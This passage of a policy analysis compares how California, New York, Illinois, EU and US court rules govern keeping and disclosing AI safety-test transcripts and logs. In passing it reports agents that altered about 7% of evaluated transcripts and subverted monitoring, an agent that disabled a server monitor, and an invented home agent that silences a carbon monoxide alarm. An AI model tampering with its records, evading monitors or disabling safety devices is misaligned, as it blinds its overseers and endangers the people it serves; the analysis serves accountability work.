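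The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, which is its published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The duty to keep redacted material is not on the list of violations. A developer that promised in its framework to save every transcript for five years could face a penalty for deleting them early, but the law does not require that promise, and the possible penalty gives developers a reason not to make it.

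California's legislators shifted the burden of persuasion for claims of retaliation against employees. If an employee responsible for safety shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. No such rule applies to a developer that cannot produce its test records. Still, the protection for employees may help outsiders more than the retention duty does. An employee who knew why the 16 runs were missing could tell the attorney general, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or created a serious danger.

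### New York: the testing clause that disappeared

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the same retention period for the developer's written safety protocol.

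An amendment later removed the clause. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that has no duty to record tests. Its retention duty, the same as California's, covers only redacted information and lasts five years.

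The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after the governor signed it, so the testing clause may technically have been in effect for eight days.

The clause would not have guaranteed access to the full evaluation record, because enough detail to replicate the server test would include the prompts, tools, settings and grading rubric, but not necessarily the 200 transcripts. Even so, it would have made developers write down the test conditions while someone still knew them, which none of the three states now requires.

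Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* observes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Some summaries still mix the old and new versions of the New York law. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts New York's catastrophic risk threshold at 100 deaths or injuries, but the amended text uses 50.

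New York differs from California mainly in enforcement. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps make developers publish how many runs they excluded from a test. Its authority to make them keep transcripts is less certain, because the amended text mentions reporting and publication but not retention.

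### Illinois: an auditor with access

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on July 6, 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings.

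The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. These materials probably include evaluation records, because the audit covers the law's ban on misleading statements, and an auditor can hardly decide whether a figure like "about 3%" is misleading without looking at the runs behind it. A developer could argue that the auditor only has to confirm that the company published a summary and followed its framework. The auditor also only has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied," which leaves room for a light inspection.

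Even on the broader reading, the auditor can see only records that exist, and the Illinois law does not require developers to log their tests or keep the logs until the auditor arrives. If a developer tests a model in February and deletes the transcripts in June, an auditor who visits in December will find only the system card and perhaps a spreadsheet of verdicts.

The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removing materials. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they conflict with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that auditors keep records detailed enough for another auditor to verify their work. If the first auditor could not copy the 16 excluded transcripts and the developer later deleted them, a second auditor would have nothing to check. The law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, which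 may give an auditor grounds to object to extreme restrictions.

In Illinois, state officials see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted audit report with a summary and sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they request access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. Illinois sets no such period for the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

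The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. This could help outsiders decide how much to trust it, because a report based only on interviews and policy documents deserves less trust than one whose auditor drew transcripts at random. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify their claims. That should make companies easier to compare, but software cannot recover runs that a summary leaves out.

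The penalties match New York's and apply to a developer that fails to have an audit performed. The law has no separate penalty for refusing to show an auditor a particular document. A court might decide that an audit without access to important records does not satisfy the law, or the auditor might report the refusal as a breach, but the developer could dispute either.

### What incident reports leave out

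Raw records matter most in serious incidents, as METR's work at OpenAI showed. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the three state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three define a reportable incident in the same way.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first two conditions but that the third was the hardest to satisfy.

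They wrote in July, before METR and OpenAI published their reports. METR's discovery that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated strengthens the argument for deception. But OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see, and a lawyer could still dispute whether the attack demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Settling either point would require the transcripts, and the law gives officials no specific right to them before a company decides whether it has to report.

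A developer may have to disclose very little even about a reportable incident. It has to supply the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The short deadlines are a good reason to keep the first report brief, but none of the three laws requires the developer to send more information later. OpenAI could have complied by sending one paragraph and withholding all 1,300 transcripts.

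Arnold and Llerena recommend that a company send a simple notice at first, then a fuller report once it has contained the incident or when officials ask for it. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until something has gone wrong. This seems right given METR's experience at OpenAI.

Reporting duties can backfire. If a company has to report whatever its risk assessments find, but no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting bad results by testing less thoroughly. A duty to keep transcripts would create the same temptation, so it would work better alongside a list of tests that every large developer has to perform.

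### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 regard it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, argues that rules written too early may be ineffective and hard to change, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It supports an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

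Combining trust with verification is a sensible aim, but SB 53 does much more for trust. Officials receive summaries and have no express power to compare them with the original test records. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, writing that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A modest change would let the Office of Emergency Services inspect the evaluation record behind any published safety summary.

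Some of the report's contributors now hold jobs in which they could influence what happens next. One writer works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an advisory group member works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that they came after the work was complete. The contributors' experience is valuable, but two of them now work for companies that SB 53 regulates.

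Government testing would not automatically make the evidence public. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for documents about the federal government's voluntary framework for testing AI, and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents, in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

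The dispute concerns documents about the framework, which may not include any test transcripts. It matters here because outsiders cannot judge government test results without knowing how the testing works. If the dispute returns to court, FOIA puts the burden on the agency to justify its refusal. By contrast, a developer that redacts its system card under SB 53 only has to describe its reasons in the card.

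### The European Union: documents, samples and access to the model

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and imposes extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk." A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Models trained with fewer operations may also qualify. The European Commission explains that the level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for models used in AI agents.

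Unlike the state laws, the AI Act requires developers to create documentation of how they tested a model and what they found. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It could ask for the transcripts of the 16 excluded runs if it could explain why they were necessary. California's and New York's AI laws don't give state officials an equivalent power.

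Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act's main practical remedy for a missing record is therefore to repeat the evaluation, which could check the 3% rate but not explain the 16 excluded runs.

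Article 101 gives companies a much stronger reason to cooperate than the American penalties do. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently refuses a request for information, denies access to the model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

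A developer that handed over 184 of 200 transcripts as if they were the full set could be fined for giving an "incomplete" answer, even if all 184 were authentic. If the developer had never logged the test and truthfully said so, its answer would be complete even though its records were not. The Commission would then have to show that the developer had breached its duty to document its testing.

According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market.

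### Five samples from each evaluation

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more specific rules about evaluation records. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for an agent may be transcripts of whole runs. It must also include any other runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

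This is the only arrangement among the four that routinely puts original test outputs in front of a regulator. Five samples would help an official understand how a test works and might reveal an obvious fault, such as a broken tool. They are far too few to check a rate. If the developer of the server test drew five transcripts from the 184 runs it counted, the chance of including even one of the 6 that its grader and employee agreed were attacks would be

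$$1 - \frac{\binom{178}{5}}{\binom{184}{5}} \approx 15\%$$

The AI Office would need about 72 of the 184 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 6. The separate rule about important runs may require the developer to include all 6, but that rule relies on the developer's judgment, and a random sample is most useful when someone doubts that judgment. Like an auditor, the AI Office would also need to sample from a list of all 200 runs to have any chance of seeing the 16 excluded ones.

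*Overview of the Code of Practice* states that signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. A company that kept its transcripts that long could easily have searched them for the January 2026 breach that Anthropic found in August, or for one from several years earlier.

It is less clear whether these records must include every transcript. A developer could save a detailed description of the test and its results, delete the transcripts, and argue that it had complied. It would then have trouble supplying a larger sample on request, so a careful signatory would keep the transcripts. The code would still be clearer if it set an explicit retention period for them.

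The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, signatories have to publish only high-level summaries, and only when this is necessary to reduce risks. They need not publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer." Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore eventually learn more from the EU than from the companies in their own states.

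### No presumption from a missing record

The table compares the four sets of rules, using the amended version of the New York law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer record? | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same summaries; auditor writes a yearly report | Documentation of tests and results; under the code, at least five random samples per evaluation |
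| For how long? | Five years, for redacted information | Five years, for redacted information | Five years for redacted information; deployment plus five years for the audit report | At least ten years under the code |
| Who may see it? | Public and state office see summaries | Public and state office see summaries | Public and state see summaries and a redacted audit report; auditor sees necessary materials | Commission sees documentation, samples and other necessary information; public sees some summaries |
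| What may the developer redact? | Trade secrets and material affecting security, public safety or legal duties | Same as California | Same as California, including in the state's copy of the audit report | Very little in the AI Office's copy; sensitive details in public summaries |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
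| Do the rules reach raw records? | No | No | Probably, through the auditor | Yes, through samples and requests |

None of these laws lets a regulator presume that a model is dangerous because a record is missing. A regulator may be able to punish the developer for breaking a duty, but it has to establish the danger with other evidence. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, for example, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and a missing record would not be enough to meet that standard.

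The AI Act's presumption about computing power shows that legislators will use a presumption when they consider it reliable. Computing power is fairly easy to measure and somewhat related to what a model can do, and the provider can argue that its model is an exception. A missing transcript is harder to interpret, because the developer may have deleted it on a routine schedule or never made it.

Without a presumption against developers that fail to produce records, a developer may be better off with no record than with a bad one. In California, transcripts showing a 13% rate could expose a company to customer lawsuits, a delayed release and a penalty for its misleading 3% claim. If the company had deleted the transcripts under a routine schedule before anyone threatened to sue, SB 53 would not penalize the deletion, and the attorney general would have much less evidence about the claim. Other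 areas of law address this incentive more directly. The Federal Trade Commission can demand proof of advertising claims, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product was defective when the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

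## The EU Product Liability Directive: a presumption when evidence is not disclosed

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), requires a court to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. The Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It now covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires.

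The Directive compensates only natural persons. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for work. A company whose server failed after an agent disabled its monitor would therefore have no claim. Harm from bad advice is probably excluded too. Wagner's expert opinion for the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), concludes that someone who fell ill after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice could not use these rules, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. The rules are a much better fit for harm caused by an agent that operates equipment in someone's home.

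### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to write the Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. The original text read "after 9 December," which left a gap for products released that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial change made through a software update counts as a new release, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) published by the Council of the EU. An agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after a substantial update.

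Many countries were late in putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and 12 other states as having drafts. Germany published its law on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found no significant progress in 13 states, including France and Spain. Ireland had still not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

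These delays matter because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that hasn't passed a law implementing the Directive, the claimant would have to rely on existing national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### From a plausible claim to a presumption

A claimant can ask for disclosure under the Directive only after suing, and Article 9 requires them to present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility" of the claim. Nobody yet knows how demanding this test is. The law firm Freshfields asks whether a logically coherent story would be enough.

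If the claim is plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal," but only what is necessary and proportionate. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists testing materials and product monitoring data among the evidence a German court might order disclosed. The court can also require the defendant to present complex evidence in an understandable form. For transcripts that run to millions of tokens, this could mean a summary written by the developer, so a claimant has good reason to ask for the originals too.

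Trade secrets do not automatically block disclosure, but the court must consider them and can restrict access to documents and hearings or allow only redacted versions. Germany goes further by letting a court appoint an expert to examine secret material in separate proceedings, where only the other side's lawyers may see it. A&O Shearman gives source code and training data as examples of such material, and transcripts of a dangerous-capability test seem equally suitable. These protections weaken the argument that a developer must choose between protecting its secrets and answering a claim.

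If the defendant still fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective. By contrast, the California jury instructions described earlier let jurors decide whether to infer anything from missing evidence. The defendant may rebut the presumption, but the Directive does not specify whether some credible evidence of safety is enough or whether the evidence must convince the court.

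### An invented case: the silenced alarm

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls home heating and appliances. A woman in Germany buys it in 2027 and asks it to keep her bedroom warm overnight. Her carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting off the boiler, and at 2:10 a.m. her phone receives a notification that the agent has "paused an interruption." She wakes up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

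The developer cites its system card, which reports that the agent disabled no safety devices in 200 simulated homes. The resident submits her medical records and the notification. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the developer to produce the 200 transcripts. The developer has them in an archive but does not hand them over.

The court must now presume that the agent was defective. It does not have to conclude that the transcripts show the agent disabling alarms, or that the agent disabled this one. The resident still has to prove her injury, and her medical records should be enough to do that.

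The resident must also prove that the defect caused her injury, unless another presumption applies. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation once it has "been established" that the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If the defect is a tendency to silence alarms, carbon monoxide poisoning is an obvious result. But a presumption of defectiveness based on withheld transcripts does not identify a particular defect, and the Directive does not make clear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. Her lawyer should therefore describe the alleged defect precisely and look for evidence of what happened that night.

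The developer's best rebuttal might come from the logs of the home's heating system and alarm. If they show that the agent never sent the alarm a command and that the alarm's battery had died a week earlier, the developer could disprove causation and perhaps rebut the presumption of a defect as well. If they show that the agent silenced the alarm, the resident has direct evidence of what went wrong and has little need for the transcripts.

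Re-running the evaluation would help the developer less. Even if 3,000 new simulations produced no disabled alarms, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. If 100,000 households faced this situation once a year, that rate would mean 100 disabled alarms a year, and a court might well consider such a product unsafe.

The developer could instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under Article 11 the developer must prove this, so the missing transcripts would count against it again. Wagner writes that no manufacturer is known to have succeeded with this defense under the German law in 40 years. The developer also could not escape liability by showing that the fault first appeared in a later software update that it controlled.

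### When disclosure does not help

Even if the developer hands over everything, the resident's expert may still be unable to work out why the agent acted as it did. Article 10(4) provides a separate presumption for this situation. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely.

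The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the recitals, the claimant should give arguments for why proof is so difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The developer can contest each point. In the resident's case, the notification and the timing of her poisoning might be enough to show that a defect is likely.

This presumption helps claimants most in countries whose courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability. It helps less where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive," which would make the presumption easier to obtain, but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows such differences.

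The IADC's *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, which presents the view of defense lawyers, objects that the burden of proof can shift even when a company has disclosed everything required. Under the recitals, the claimant must still show likelihood, which is a reasonable answer for this presumption because it avoids a full reversal. The lawyers have a better case against the presumption for withheld evidence, since it lets a court presume a defect when the claimant has shown only that the claim is plausible. But a company can avoid that presumption by handing over the evidence it has.

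### Records that were never made or no longer exist

The developer in the invented case had its transcripts. If it had never logged the test or had deleted the files, the result would depend on what "fails to disclose" means. No court could have settled that by early December 2026, because the Directive did not yet apply to any product. The table gives the most likely readings.

| Why the transcripts are missing | Must the court presume a defect for non-disclosure? |
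|---|---|
| Never made | Probably not, because the developer never had them |
| Lawfully expired | Probably not, if no copy survives |
| Destroyed after the claim began | Unclear, because the wording favors the developer and the purpose favors the claimant |
| Withheld | Yes, if they are relevant and the court ordered disclosure |
| Altered | Probably, if the developer keeps the originals and hands over only the altered versions |

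The main support for the first two readings is that Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The German government wrote in a reply printed by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that the disclosure rules apply only to evidence manufacturers already have and create no new duties to document anything.

Under the recitals, the evidence to be disclosed includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying available evidence. A court could therefore order a developer without transcripts to list all 200 runs using its server records and surviving verdicts, but could not expect it to reconstruct what the agent wrote in each run.

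It is less clear whether the presumption applies when a developer deliberately destroys the files. Deleted files are no longer at the developer's disposal, but according to the recitals, the presumption exists to give defendants an incentive to disclose. Letting a developer avoid it by deleting the files after receiving the claim would defeat that purpose. A court could interpret the Directive to prevent this, or it could turn to national law, which the recitals allow to set other sanctions for non-disclosure.

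The claimant may also struggle to show which row of the table applies. A developer could falsely claim that it never saved the transcripts, and the Directive does not specify who must prove whether they exist. Hashes published at the time of the test would at least show that the files once existed.

A developer that keeps no records may still face a presumption on other grounds. Article 10 also requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* counts breaches of the EU AI Act among such breaches, and the recitals mention products that lack a legally required means of logging their own operation. That example concerns logs of the product in use, so a court would have to go further to apply the presumption to missing transcripts of a safety test, especially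 if only a voluntary code required the developer to keep them.

The Directive therefore reduces but does not remove a developer's incentive to keep no records. Someone who is injured can generally sue up to ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A developer that deletes its transcripts after one year may have to defend itself against a claim without its best evidence of safety.

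### When another company holds the transcripts

The company that sells an agent may have built it on another developer's model. The seller probably does not have the model developer's transcripts at its disposal, so if the resident sues only the seller, its failure to produce them would not trigger the presumption. She could also sue the model developer, because the Directive makes a component's manufacturer liable if a defect in the component made the product defective.

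German courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence. Such an order could reach an outside evaluator that kept the only transcripts of a confidential test. But a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to disclose does not create a presumption against the defendant. Suing the model developer directly would therefore put more pressure on it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

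In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on proving fault. Article 3 of the proposal would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to preserve and disclose evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a provider disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the provider rebutted the presumption.

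A breached duty of care means that someone behaved carelessly, while a defect means that the product was not safe enough. The resident with the silenced alarm does not need to prove carelessness under the Product Liability Directive, so she loses little without that presumption. The power to order preservation would have helped her more, because it dealt directly with records at risk of deletion. The proposal could also have helped with some harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as discrimination.

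The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw it.

### Objections from industry and consumer groups

German industry groups opposed the new disclosure rules. DIHK, the chamber of industry and commerce, argued in *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation. The industry federation BDI warned of abusive lawsuits in a Bundestag Lobbyregister entry (2026). The law firm CMS suggests that the threat of a presumption may lead manufacturers to disclose massive amounts of material. That would also hurt claimants, who could easily miss a few important transcripts among thousands.

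The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, wanted an explicit ban on fishing expeditions, meaning requests made in the hope of finding something useful. Because asking costs claimants nothing, it also doubted the government's forecast that they would seek disclosure in only 10% of cases. The government replied that the relevance and proportionality requirements already excluded such requests, and parliament did not add the ban.

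Consumer advocates thought the rules were too weak. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Felix Methmann of the consumer federation vzbv called for an enforceable right to information before a lawsuit. Wagner saw little practical need for one, since a company that knows a court can order disclosure has reason to show its evidence early to deter a hopeless claim.

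Wagner's argument works best when the company's evidence is favorable. A developer whose transcripts show its agent silencing alarms has no reason to volunteer them, and the injured person must decide without seeing them whether to risk the cost of a lawsuit. Without the notification on her phone, the resident might never have suspected the agent, and she would have had much more trouble showing that her claim was plausible.

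## American lawsuits over withheld and missing logs

American federal courts have no equivalent of the Directive's presumption for undisclosed evidence. A claimant must get a company's records through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side hands over material the other requests. The material must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case, and companies contest both points.

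Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied these disputes in lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They found a recurring Catch-22 in which the company argues that the claimant has not shown why the records are necessary, but the claimant could show this only by seeing them. They chose their cases partly from memory and news reports, so the study can't show how often this happens across all AI lawsuits. For one program, however, they counted every dispute they could find.

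### The fight over TrueAllele's source code

TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors use its results in criminal trials, and defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code. Its maker, Cybergenetics, says the code is a trade secret.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. It reasoned that patents and published articles described the method, and that the defense evidently understood the method, which weakened its claim to need the code. The court also relied on expert testimony and validation studies. Much of this evidence came from Perlin, the program's developer, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

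A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The court noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that the version of TrueAllele in the case was newer than every validation study the state cited. Cybergenetics had offered access only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and no electronic devices. It also wanted an automatic $1 million penalty and $3 million in insurance coverage. The court thought these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits what the recipients may do with the material.

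The defense in *Pickett* could explain what might be wrong with TrueAllele's code before seeing it, an advantage most claimants lack. It could do so only because another court had already ordered disclosure of the code for FST, a similar DNA program, to an earlier defendant. An audit had found that FST left out some of the DNA data in a way that overstated the likelihood of guilt, which nobody could have discovered from a description of the method.

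*Pickett* is the better guide for safety tests. A system card resembles the validation studies in that case because the developer writes it and may have tested a different version of the model. Someone seeking the transcripts could also cite the 25 flawed tasks in tau-Bench Airline as evidence that a description of a test can hide serious faults.

Most courts have followed *Chubbs*, however. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The three exceptions were among the more recent cases, and in each the defense had pointed to errors that independent reviewers found in comparable software. These figures concern source code in criminal trials, so they do not show how courts would rule when a customer sues an AI developer over its logs.

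### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues suggest that judges resolve such disputes with a three-part test built from existing legal principles. The judge first compares the models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure that each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

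If the request survives, the judge works out the minimum access the claimant needs to reproduce the elements of the claim. For the customer whose server failed, this might be the chance to run the same model with the same prompt and tools. The customer may ask for something else, such as the 200 transcripts, if it offers at least as much benefit relative to its risk:

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \geq \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}}$$

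Here *B* is what the claimant would have to spend to create equivalent access, and *R* is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose running the model is worth $200,000 to the claimant and gives the developer a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. The ratio *B*/*R* is 2. If the transcripts are worth $150,000 to the claimant and their expected cost to the developer is $50,000, the ratio is 3 and the request passes.

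In the final step, the company may offer an alternative to granting access, such as a neutral expert or a secure room, or it may accept an adverse inference. Any alternative must let the claimant prove the same point, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be no worse than that of access.

This step depends on the paper's claim that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer that has retired its older models might let a publisher search the training data instead of querying those models. Charnock and colleagues doubted that such substitution works for outside safety evaluators.

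One of the paper's cases also shows the limits of substitution. Teachers in Houston challenged a secret formula that their school district used in firing decisions. Their expert got far more access to the code than a teacher would have had, but still couldn't reproduce the formula's scores because each score depended on data about every other teacher. Substitution seems most promising in disputes about how a system generally behaves, not about particular past runs.

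A related problem is that the formula values access by the cost of recreating the records, but nobody can recreate the transcripts of past runs. A developer that had deleted its transcripts would also defeat the request at the first step, because the customer could not prove the point even with every remaining file. The test may help a claimant with withheld records but is of little use once the records are gone.

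The Houston court declined to order disclosure of the formula, reasoning that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district later settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify. The ruling rested on constitutional limits that apply to public bodies but not to private developers. Even so, a court or regulator could similarly let a developer keep its transcripts secret if it stops relying on the results.

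### Chat logs in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. These logs record conversations with ordinary users rather than safety evaluations, but the law firm Anderson Kill suggests the case may become the first significant test of when AI companies must produce their logs.

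The parties first fought over whether OpenAI had to keep the logs. As Cen and colleagues recount, the plaintiffs learned in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving output logs since they sued, although they had asked it to. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to save all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with privacy laws and with its commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

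The order's general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and any new logs associated with web domains that the news organizations had identified.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that this would violate its users' privacy. According to Law360, Wang answered that the company had not shown why removing those details and relying on existing court orders would be inadequate. She also rejected OpenAI's objection to the burden of producing so many chats. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered the sample small beside the "tens of billions" of logs OpenAI held. Twenty million is at most 0.2% of that total.

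OpenAI proposed searching the 20 million chats itself and producing only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected the proposal and in December declined to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law."

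There were good reasons to reject OpenAI's proposal. A search for copied passages could miss paraphrases, and the plaintiffs would also need chats that contained none of their material to calculate how common copying was. But even the full sample has gaps. Anderson Kill notes that it covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and chats from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. If people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely to delete their chats, the sample would understate the copying.

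In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. In ordering their production, Wang recognized that a system's behavior after a fix may reveal little about its behavior before. For the same reason, the customer suing over a failed server would want transcripts from the version of the agent that was running when the server failed.

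### What carries over to safety tests

The privacy objection should be weaker for most safety tests. If judges can protect real people's conversations well enough to order disclosure, a developer will have trouble arguing that the privacy of simulated customers prevents it. The need to keep information about dangerous capabilities secret is a stronger objection. A court could allow only the lawyers and their experts to see transcripts containing such information, but it would have to consider whether the experts could store the transcripts safely.

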